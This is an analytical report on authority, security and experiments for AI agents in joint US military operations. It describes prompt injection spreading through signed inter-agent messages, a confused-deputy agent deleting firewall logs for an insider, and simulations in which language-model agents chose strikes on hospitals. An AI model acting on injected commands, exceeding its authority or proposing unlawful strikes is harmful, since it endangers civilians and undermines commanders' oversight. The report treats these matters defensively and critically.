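Suppose the task force commander takes the destroyer back at 13:00 on Wednesday to search for a missing boat. If the ship last received the list of cancelled permissions at 11:00, its agent will still accept the Army's request. Permissions that expire sooner reduce this risk, but an Army agent with a poor link may then be unable to renew one when it has a good reason to move the ship. A staff could set different rules for different requests. The Navy agent might accept a six-hour-old list before sharing a weather report, but need one less than ten minutes old, or a human's confirmation,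 before scheduling a move.

Someone also has to remember to cancel the permission. Staff officers might learn of the change from a new order while the agents still use a separate list that nobody has updated. *Provable Authority* avoids this by checking agents against the same authority record that governs human delegates. One change to that record would then apply to the major and both of his agents.

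An agent that serves two commanders is harder to manage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent line of permission is valid. A weather agent could keep working for the naval commander after the land commander withdrew her permission. But an agent might also keep its access through an old permission that nobody remembers giving.

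Cancelling a permission may not stop an action that has already started. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human oversight that may include a way to interrupt or halt agents.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which no person, device or program gets access just because it is already on the network. Older networks check users when they connect, then leave the systems inside open to them. A zero trust network checks every request and grants access only to what the requester needs.

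Systems of agents need to check identity and permission for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that systems which check only at start-up can keep applying an approval after it should have ended. They recommend a central service that decides whether to allow each request while the agent is running.

A ship can't always reach a central service, so it would need its own copy of the rules and would have to work with somewhat old information, as it does with cancelled permissions. Zero trust also doesn't show whether a permitted request is a good idea, so the Army agent could have valid permission to move the ship and still choose the wrong beach.

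### How authority grows by accident

Agents can also get around a limit without breaking it. Suppose an Army supply agent isn't allowed to see ships' positions, but a Navy agent is. The Army agent asks the Navy agent where the nearest ship with spare fuel is. If the Navy agent uses its own access and replies with a position, the Army agent gets information its owner never allowed it to have, even though nobody stole a password and both agents did their normal jobs.

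Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In one of the Five Eyes agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent wide access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them.

One remedy is for the Navy agent to use only the access it shares with whoever made the original request. It must therefore know who that was, even if the request has passed through two other agents. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry that information along the chain, according to NIST. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that an orchestrator check any permissions a sub-agent requests against what the task needs, so that the sub-agent doesn't automatically inherit its parent's permissions.

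Applying the remedy strictly would stop much useful work, since the Army needs to know when a ship can arrive even if it can't know where the ship is. The Navy could let its agent give arrival times but not positions. But an Army agent that is told "two hours" and knows the ship's top speed is 30 knots can work out that the ship is within 60 nautical miles of its destination. People who know the operation have to decide whether that is acceptable.

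### How one bad file reaches every service

A valid signature shows who sent a report but doesn't prove that the report is true. Suppose someone plants a false entry in an Army file, stating that the southern beach is closed. An Army agent reads the file and sends a signed summary to the Navy agent, which removes the beach from its schedule. An Air Force agent reads the Navy's schedule and redirects a supply flight. When the task force commander asks about the beach, agents from all three services report that it is closed, all relying on the same false entry.

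All three sources depend on one file, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If each source is wrong one time in ten, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten, or higher if an enemy chose which file to change. If the sources were independent, it would be only one in a thousand.

The file could also contain an instruction. Language models take in both facts and instructions as text, and may follow a command hidden in a document they were only supposed to read. This is called prompt injection. An agent that follows such a command may pass it to other agents, which trust the message because it comes from a known agent.

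False information can spread without an attacker. The Five Eyes agencies also describe how agents can make up an answer when part of a system fails, which other agents then accept as true. An outdated fuel figure could spread between the services in the same way.

Keeping the source attached to each fact would help. If the Air Force agent's report showed that its information about the beach came from the Army file, the commander would know to send someone to look. Staff who later found the false entry could trace which plans had relied on it. The agencies recommend confirming critical information against several sources, keeping parts of the system separate, and having agents consider how trustworthy each source is. They also suggest having agents check each other's outputs, which is less useful if the agents all read the same file.

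### Official advice and unfinished standards

CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and, until security practices and standards mature, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. In June, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence systems. The National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Pentagon.

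The guidance is not binding, and the Pentagon can reasonably argue that Agent Network leaves decisions to commanders. But intelligence systems are sensitive, and the agencies also say never to give agents broad access to sensitive data. The Pentagon may have stronger protections than it has described in public, but if it doesn't, it is moving faster than its own security specialists recommend.

Standards for this are still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, NIST staff asked the public such basic questions as how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,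 2026), a listing for a November conference talk. The listing still described NIST's demonstration project as "planned".

Other parts of the work have moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. They cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in its series on agents.

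Agents can also use some older standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives programs their own cryptographic identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the underlying systems are still maturing and don't yet provide the detail that agents and their users expect.

NIST's first project will focus on agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. In a joint force, another service's agents fall somewhere between the two. The Navy has good reason to trust the Army, but it doesn't control the Army's agents or see how they work. The problem extends beyond the military. The intelligence official Doug Cossa noted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the US government has no unified system for identifying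 agents across its agencies.

### How many agents are there?

Nobody has published a count of the US military's agents. The usual figure, over 100,000, counts only those users have created on GenAI.mil, and doesn't show how many are still running. Users had reached that figure by the spring, and ServiceNow's *Why the DOW's 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, an advertisement from around October 2026 for a report on the company's oversight software, still used it. The total could be much higher by now.

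It also isn't clear what a register should count as an agent. If an agent launches five sub-agents for ten minutes to compare routes, the register could list one agent or six. A sub-agent that makes a harmful request might be gone before anyone looks for it.

A security official not directly affiliated with Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. The stronger claim, that governing all the agents will be nearly impossible, is the reporter's paraphrase.

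Rough arithmetic supports the official. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). If three people each spent 1,800 hours a year reviewing 100,000 agents, they would have about three minutes for each agent. Reviewing individual agents may not be that office's job, but spending one day on each would take more than 400 people a full year. Most of the checking would have to be automatic, with people concentrating on the agents that can do the most damage.

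### A joint register

A joint task force could start with a smaller list, covering only the agents that take part in its operation. An entry for the Army's scheduling agent might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Army scheduling agent 17, with its own public key |
| Owner | A named major and his unit |
| Software | Supplier, model version and date of the last test |
| May read | Pick-up times and the number of people waiting |
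| May do | Request moves by ships assigned to the evacuation |
| May pass work to | No other agent |
| Authority | Land component commander, through the major |
| Entry ends | Friday midnight, unless the owner renews it |
| To stop it | A duty officer's number, and who may revoke its access |

The register should control access as well as provide information. The Five Eyes agencies recommend regularly comparing it with the agents that are running and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If the register lists 40 agents and 43 are running, the three extra agents must identify themselves before they can do anything. If only 37 are running, someone should find out what happened to the other three and cancel any keys they no longer need.

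If unlisted agents are refused, a clerk who deletes the wrong entry could cut off the agent scheduling the evacuation, so the staff needs a quick way to restore entries. The register would also be valuable to an enemy, because it lists which agents have access to what. Each service could keep its own register and share only the entries an operation needs, but then the task force would depend on three services to keep their lists up to date.

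Even an accurate register would miss an agent running under a person's own login, because the agent's activity appears on the network as that person's. NIST also notes that agents on people's own computers are hard to manage from a central list. A registered agent may behave differently after its supplier updates the model, and the register won't show that an agent has just read a false report about the beach.

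The register also would not show what happens when permitted actions combine. Suppose an Army agent may cancel flights that its units no longer need, and an Air Force agent may reassign idle aircraft. The Army agent cancels a medical flight by mistake. Two minutes later, the Air Force agent finds the aircraft idle and sends it to collect cargo. Both agents acted within their registered permissions, but together they left the wounded without an aircraft.

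## What have experiments shown?

The US Air Force has run the most detailed public tests of AI in military planning. Software produced plans much faster than people did, and in one test the best program's plans were also more often usable. The tests are weaker evidence on whether agents from different services can work together, because a single department ran them. Civilian research on teams of agents partly addresses that question, and its results are less encouraging.

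### The DASH series

The Air Force calls its tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, programmers spend two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force has split command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint covers one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Testing one decision at a time makes the results easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether a tool's output for one decision helps with the next.

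US and Canadian personnel took part in the first DASH sprint in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). They ran a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said the software sped up decision-making sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the new software after working through a similar scenario. Having half the crews start with the new software would have helped separate its effect from that of practice.

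### DASH 2

For the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built software that ranks the available weapons for a target a crew has already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

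A few days after that account appeared, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind DASH, was more cautious. He told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor but didn't allow for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to add all the checks, and expected later versions to make fewer errors.

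Both accounts could be right. If many of the people's plans were also flawed, the software could match them and still produce many plans that wouldn't work. Henley gives no accuracy figure for people in this sprint. She reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and gives an estimate that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to over 90%.

If a tool that is right 70% of the time offers 300 options for a problem, about 90 of them are bad. The programs ranked their options, so a battle manager would mostly see the few ranked highest, but the published figures don't show how often the top option was sound.

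The accounts also disagree about speed. By Claude's figures, the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds and people wrote three in about 16 minutes. That makes the software 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were "sixteen-fold faster". That would mean the software took about one minute, so he may have timed more of the process than the calculation itself. The software was clearly much faster, but these figures don't show how much time a crew would save between receiving a problem and choosing a plan.

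DASH 2 also included simulated Army air-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units. Several battle managers found these hard to use but said the exercise made them think of options outside the Air Force. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

This may be DASH 2's most useful finding for joint operations. Software can suggest a ship an airman wouldn't have considered, but the airman is also less likely to notice if the ship is wrong for the job. The errors Claude described are the sort a specialist catches, so a joint staff would probably need someone from the Navy to check any plan that relies on a destroyer.

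The developers also struggled to combine data from different sources, and Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, counts incompatible data formats among his toughest problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The data problems that arise between services therefore also arise within a single service.

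### DASH 3

The third sprint took place in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Seven teams built tools that wrote whole courses of action. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

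Ohlund said the software's recommendations were "up to 90% faster" and took "under one minute". The two figures describe different gains. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95%. The figures may come from different tools or problems.

The accuracy comparison is also uneven because it sets the best machine against typical human performance. Henley does not report the average for all the software or the score of the best human crew. She does not say how many plans the percentages cover, and 97% of 30 plans would be much weaker evidence than 97% of 3,000.

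Ohlund told Breaking Defense about several more limits of the experiment. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on equipment. Unlike the best software, people forgot parts of it under pressure.

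According to Ohlund, the company behind the 97% score had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its program. The result therefore compares stressed people who had just read an unfamiliar briefing with software whose developers had prepared the same material for it.

Joint headquarters face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the software's advantage could be real and useful. But if the port closes during an operation and a new fuel report arrives in another format, people or software must prepare the data again before the program can plan with it. Neither the 19 minutes nor the "under one minute" includes the time for that work.

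The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model has made up. It is hard to tell how reassuring this is without knowing how many outputs they checked. If they checked 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, since at that rate about one in twenty samples of 100 outputs would contain no hallucinations.

The simulator also couldn't fully include weather, so staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield. DASH 3 was therefore probably a weak test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described, in which a program overlooks how cloud affects a sensor.

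One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps his team considers necessary for a plan that forces can carry out.

### Connecting several tools

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger test called MASH, which linked tools for three decisions. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the support those forces would need and produced courses of action. Different companies built the tools in each simulation, and an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

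Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that a laboratory set a common interface, and users saw the same screens whichever company's software was running. This is good evidence that one owner can make several suppliers' planning tools work together.

A chain of tools can also pass on mistakes. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and no tool can repair an earlier error, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time. The Air Force has not published figures showing how close MASH came to that rate.

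The most specific published result is an estimate by Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the tool, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends resembled those of the previous sprints but analysis was still under way.

MASH was the first test in this series in which members of another service, the Space Force, took an active part. The Space Force belongs to the same military department as the Air Force. In a further sprint in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes participants who found that air and space decisions posed much the same problems, but gives no figures for speed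 or accuracy.

An Air Force officer called the MASH software "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The Air Force hopes to invite those services to later tests, which would be a harder trial of the method. The companies at MASH had a strong incentive to build to the Air Force's interface, but the Navy already has its own systems and may not want to rebuild them around another service's orchestrator.

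### Three designs for an AI staff

The Air Force tests mostly leave the organisation of the human staff unchanged. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Matthew Strohmeyer of Scale AI compare three designs for a smaller staff supported by agents.

The *Networked Staff* keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and logistics, and gives each one an agent. The agents pass their work to each other, and officers review it. In the *Relational Staff*, separate groups of agents each write a complete plan, and a human, probably the commander, chooses between them. For the coastal evacuation, one group might plan to take everyone out by road and another by sea. In the *Adaptive Staff*, officers work with a planning agent, while other agents keep checking its plans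 against supplies, readiness and enemy movements and sending back changes.

The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers to develop and challenge the designs. They then had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assess how each staff would cope with three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a firepower strike against bases and headquarters, and a landing. They repeated this to get 90 scores for each design. These are the averages, apparently out of five:

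| Design | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Overall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall, but the Relational Staff won the landing scenario. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that an operation across several domains may benefit more from human judgement about how the parts fit together. The Adaptive Staff's published overall average seems to be wrong. If each scenario counts equally, it should be 4.23, which would still put the Adaptive Staff first. The other two designs' averages match their scenario scores.

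A bigger weakness is that nobody built any of these staffs. The chatbots read descriptions and predicted how well each design would work, and a language model may rate a design highly just because its description promises constant feedback and adjustment. The differences were statistically significant, but the usual calculation assumes that the 90 scores are independent, and they came from repeated questions to three models. The significance mostly shows that the models had a fairly consistent preference.

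The study also concludes that small staffs generated more viable options faster than large traditional ones. The scores cover only the three new designs, so they can't support that comparison.

The Pentagon's CDAO funded the study. Strohmeyer, a co-author, used to run a series of experiments there and now directs strategy for "agentic warfare" at Scale AI, the lead contractor on Thunderforge. The recommendations include a larger programme of experiments under the CDAO and more spending on computing for agents, which could benefit both the CDAO and Scale AI. CSIS discloses both connections. The call for experiments is still reasonable, because comparing real staffs on a common set of scenarios would test the chatbots' predictions.

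### COA-GPT and the Army

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes Army Research Laboratory software that gives a language model excerpts of military doctrine along with text and images about a mission. The model drafts courses of action within seconds, and a commander can ask for changes. The researchers played out its plans in a militarised version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* and compared the results with those of a human expert and of programs trained by trial and error.

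A game, unlike a panel of judges, lets researchers run a plan to the end and see what happens. But a plan can score well just because it suits the game's rules. Simulated units also won't misread orders when services use the same word differently, unless somebody programs that in.

The Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, in California in July 2026. Soldiers could direct the agents by drawing on a shared map. According to the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), this was meant to help with a major scientific difficulty: communicating intent clearly to machines when soldiers and systems are spread out. The laboratory published this account while the experiment was still running and gave no measured results. It says the software "could" cut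 planning from days or hours to seconds.

Another Army project shows why drawing on a map may help. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) used an orchestrator and several specialised agents to draft part of an operations order for training officers. When the agents described the terrain in words, the models often misread the layout, confused directions or failed to connect obstacles with possible routes. Detailed maps didn't work well either, because they contained too much irrelevant information. The researchers had more success with an agent that drew a simple map showing only what the orchestrator had asked about.

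The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer ones may read maps better. The finding still bears on what agents from different services should send each other. The Navy's agent could receive an accurate sentence, such as "The road runs north of the flooded bridge," and still put the road in the wrong place. Sending the coordinates or a small map with the sentence would let the agent check where it had placed the road.

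### Legal and moral risk

A plan can be fast and, in a narrow sense, workable but still break the law. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this with language models in simulated air conflicts. Six agents, each playing an invented country, chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns from a list of 30 that included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, setting ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

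He counted how often agents chose to strike purely civilian places such as hospitals. Such strikes violate the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that attackers must tell civilians apart from military targets. Agents chose at least one in about 67% of the simulations with Meta's LLaMA-3.1, about a third of those with GPT-4o and about 17% of those with Google's Gemini-2.5. The average number per simulation was 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90, respectively. With only 30 runs per model, the difference in the number of strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA and Gemini.

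The choices also tended to get worse over time. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate the civilian casualties from each type of strike on civilian sites or dual-use sites such as railway stations. The average estimate rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test before deployment could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a long operation.

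These results don't predict how often a military system would propose an unlawful strike. The models were ordinary commercial versions and are now out of date. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the agents to choose them, and the study had no human comparison group. The agents also played whole countries, whereas a staff agent would work under rules of engagement, and ordinary software could block strikes on protected sites. Drinkall presents the work mainly as a method for comparing models.

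The number of civilian strikes depended heavily on the choice of model and little on the region. If the Army and the Navy build their agents on different models, the same orders could therefore produce noticeably different proposals. A service that changes its model supplier would need to repeat the test, even if nothing else in its system has changed.

### How teams of agents fail

Civilian researchers have looked more closely at what goes wrong between agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven systems for running teams of language-model agents on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent.

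About 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the team, for example with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from problems between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that never reached the agent that needed it. About a fifth involved poor checking or stopping too early. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. Cemri and colleagues found that better prompts were not enough and the systems needed deeper changes.

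*ToMAS* (2026) reviews several comparisons and concludes that simpler systems generally outperform more complex ones given the same budget and computing power. Asking a single model the same question several times and keeping the best answer often works as well as using a team of agents. Adding agents can make results worse once the effort of coordinating them builds up, as happened with Cursor's coding agents.

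A joint force has several agents because each service controls its own data and equipment, so it can't follow this advice and use only one. But the comparison suggests that a service shouldn't split its own work among ten agents if one can do it, since every extra agent adds another source of misunderstanding for the other services.

The evidence is also mixed. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that teams of agents pursuing a business goal achieved more than individual agents, but that their behaviour, roughly speaking, fitted less well with what people want from them. A commander who measured only how much work a team finished might miss the second effect.

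Agents can also talk each other out of the right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed attempts by teams of agents at tasks in fields such as medicine, coding and finance. Many errors appeared only after agents had seen what the others thought. Teams settled on an answer too early, ignored dissent, or dropped a correct answer that only a minority held. Failures to correct mistakes and to reach a sound decision were more common than isolated first-round errors. Because the study covered only failures, its results don't show how often discussion helps.

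In the coastal evacuation, the Army's agent might be the only one with this morning's report that the beach road has flooded, while the Navy's and Air Force's agents rely on yesterday's map. A majority vote would send the buses down the flooded road. Pitre and colleagues recommend checking evidence and preserving minority views before the agents settle on an answer. Here, that could mean showing the commander the Army agent's objection and the age of each report.

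Agents can also lose the conditions attached to a task as they pass it along. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) measures how much information a team loses, how far an instruction travels before agents forget it, how a false belief spreads, and whether private information leaks. Suppose the land commander allows beach pick-ups only in daylight, and each handover between agents keeps that condition 95% of the time. The condition then has about a 77% chance of surviving five handovers (0.95⁵). The 95% is invented, but a joint force could measure the real figure for its own agents.

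*Global Coherence* (2026) examines cases where every agent is right and the team is still wrong. The cancelled medical flight was a failure of this kind, because neither agent had the information that wounded soldiers were still waiting. In the paper's studies, the tested changes to how models reason did not remove such failures, but making the system hold the missing information did. A better model in each service's agent might therefore not have prevented the cancellation, while a shared record of patients awaiting transport probably would have.

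### When every agent uses the same model

Agents from different services may share weaknesses if they run on the same model. The Army and the Navy both use GenAI.mil, so an Army planning agent and a Navy agent that checks its work could both run on Gemini. Different instructions and data would make them behave somewhat differently, but they might still misread an unusual phrase in the same way.

Suppose three agents each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the staff accepts the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If a shared flaw causes half of each agent's mistakes, that rises to about 5.8%. If they share all their mistakes, it is 10%, and the second and third agents add cost and false confidence without improving accuracy.

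In each run of Drinkall's simulations, one model played all six countries. The later strikes may have been worse partly because agents with the same tendencies were reacting to each other. He ran no simulations with a mixture of models, so his results can't separate the effect of using one model from the effect of a long conflict.

Using different models should help, but probably by less than the number of models suggests. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the CSIS study is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who had each worked on a different kind of staff. Mixing models also brings back the problem that each tends to treat legal risk differently.

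A joint staff could fairly easily test whether different services' agents make the same mistakes by giving them all the same few hundred questions with known answers and recording which ones each agent gets wrong. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 6%, one is not much of a check on the other.

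### Tests that are still missing

None of these experiments tested agents owned by different services working on one operation while their communications failed. MASH connected tools from several companies, but through one department's orchestrator. Lott and Honary's simulated robots lost messages, but they all belonged to one team and used the same method. The Army tested its new command network with joint partners, but not with disrupted communications.

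The DASH sites were unclassified, so those tests also didn't show what happens when one agent can see secret data and another can't. Each set of problems lasted about an hour, which left little time for conditions to fade or models to drift. The published results mostly cover the software's output, and a joint commander would also want to know whether people using it made better choices than people without it.

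A useful experiment could start with the coastal evacuation. The Army, Navy and Air Force would each bring an agent with its own data and limits on what it may do. Teams would plan without agents, with agents that don't exchange messages, and with connected agents. The organisers would vary which arrangement each team tried first, to separate the effect of the software from that of practice.

The experimenters would then cut the links between the services for part of the operation and change who controls the destroyer while its agent is out of contact. They could measure how long the wounded wait, how often two aircraft go to the same place, how often an agent acts outside its authority, and how long people take to notice. Most runs would have to be simulations, because human staffs can't repeat an exercise a hundred times. A smaller number of live exercises would check whether the simulated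 staff officers behave like real ones.

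## Who commands an agent that serves several services?

Suppose the Air Force has built an agent that matches aircraft to loads. It uses a commercial company's language model and runs on that company's servers. For the coastal evacuation, the Air Force lends the agent to the task force headquarters, and the naval component's staff send it most of its work.

On Wednesday morning, a naval officer wants the agent to plan flights to the damaged ship. A task force staff officer wants to let it book aircraft, which until now it could only recommend. The Air Force office that maintains it has a new version ready. The land commander, who has just seen it leave wounded soldiers off a flight, wants it switched off.

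All four have some authority over the agent. If it were a borrowed destroyer, they could use the command terms in military doctrine to look up who decides. Those terms also help with an agent, but officers devised them for forces that can't be copied and are in only one place at a time.

### Five powers over one agent

| Power over the agent | Rough equivalent for the destroyer | Usual authority |
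|---|---|---|
| Give it work | Assign the ship a mission | Operational control |
| Direct it during one task | Tell the ship where to go | Tactical control |
| Change what it may read or do | Reorganise the group the ship belongs to | Operational control, in part |
| Update it | Overhaul the engines | Administrative control |
| Switch it off | Take the ship off a task, or out of the operation | Depends on how much stops |

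The authority to task the agent is the easiest to assign. A task force commander with operational control of the agent can give it work and decide which components it helps. Tactical control suits a scheduling agent poorly, because it is authority to direct movements and the agent doesn't move. Officers already argue about what tactical control of a ship allows. If the naval commander received tactical control of the agent, his staff could reasonably think it covered the agent's priorities, its instructions, or only the questions they send it.

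A support relationship probably works better. The naval commander sets the priorities for his requests, and the task force staff who run the agent make sure it meets them. The agent can support the land component in the same way. If there aren't enough aircraft or computing time for both, the task force commander decides who comes first.

Letting the agent book aircraft is a bigger step than giving it another job. The task force commander could let it book aircraft under his operational control. But he can't let it read the Navy's maintenance records, because the Navy owns them. A change in permissions may therefore need approval from both the commander whose forces it affects and whoever owns the data.

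It is harder to decide who should control the agent's written instructions. One line might tell it to put patients on aircraft with a medic on board, which is a choice about this operation. The next might forbid it to exceed an aircraft's maximum load, which is a safety limit the Air Force set. If both are in the same file, anyone who can edit one can probably edit the other. The Air Force would do better to enforce its limits in ordinary software that the task force can't change, and let the task force edit the remaining instructions.

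Maintenance would stay with the Air Force, but an update differs from ordinary maintenance because a new model can change how an agent interprets its instructions. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts, the number of strikes on civilian sites depended heavily on which model the agents used. Updating the agent in the middle of the evacuation is partly like replacing the officer who writes the flight schedule. The Air Force should build and test the update, but the task force commander should decide when to install it. The exception is urgent security repairs, which the Air Force could install at once while warning the task force, whose staff could check the next few schedules by hand.

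The land commander may only want the agent to stop scheduling her soldiers, and any component commander should be able to order that for his or her own forces. The task force could suspend the agent for the whole operation. The Air Force could shut the agent down entirely, which might also stop it working for a headquarters in Europe. The Air Force couldn't withdraw a squadron from an operation just because it wanted the aircraft back, so it shouldn't be able to withdraw an agent that the squadron's schedule depends on just because it wants the agent back.

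### When the agent can be copied

US doctrine does not allow two commanders to hold the same command relationship over the same force at once. An easy way to comply with this rule for software is to give each component its own copy of the agent.

However, each copy may put the same available Air Force transport on its own schedule. They run the same software, so they're quite likely to choose the same aircraft. For the crew, this is worse than dealing with a single agent that serves both components.

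Copies also diverge. After three days, the Navy's copy has stored notes about the damaged ship, and naval staff have edited its instructions. If an Air Force tester then finds a fault in the original, someone has to work out which copies share it. Ending the loan is also more complicated than it is for a destroyer, because a copy of the agent may remain on a naval server and the agent that goes back to the Air Force may have naval secrets in its memory. An order lending an agent should set how many copies the borrower may make, when it must delete them, and who keeps the memory.

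A single agent serving both the land and naval components avoids duplicate bookings but mixes the two staffs' information. If the naval staff have told it in confidence to keep a transport aircraft in reserve, and the land staff ask why no aircraft is available, it has to either reveal the reserve or leave out the real reason. Someone has to decide in advance which it should do.

With either design, the order assigning operational control has to name a particular running copy of the agent, which has its own memory and instructions.

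The services would need to agree on such terms. *Multiple Dilemmas* (Priebe, Ligor and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the Air Force based partly on more than 150 interviews, concluded that single-service initiatives cannot remove command problems that involve several services or combatant commands. It also found that planning centres on the components, so planners may lack expertise in other domains and prefer solutions from their own. The study predates today's agents, but an agent that the Air Force built and tested on air problems might have a similar bias, whoever commands it, and keep suggesting aircraft when a boat would do.

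### Tool or subordinate?

The answers also depend on whether an agent is equipment or a member of the unit. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force major and cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* for treating agents as subordinates.

His argument starts from mission command, in which subordinates act on the commander's intent even when they can't reach the commander. He thinks an agent can do that but a tool can't. He would put agents under a human commander, give them a mission and intent, and treat commander and agents together as a unit. He notes that the Army calls its mine-detection dogs a detection tool but still assigns missions to dog teams and tracks their readiness. He also cites a June presidential memorandum that calls for autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command". He argues that respecting a rule requires the ability to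 break it, and he knows of no tool with that ability.

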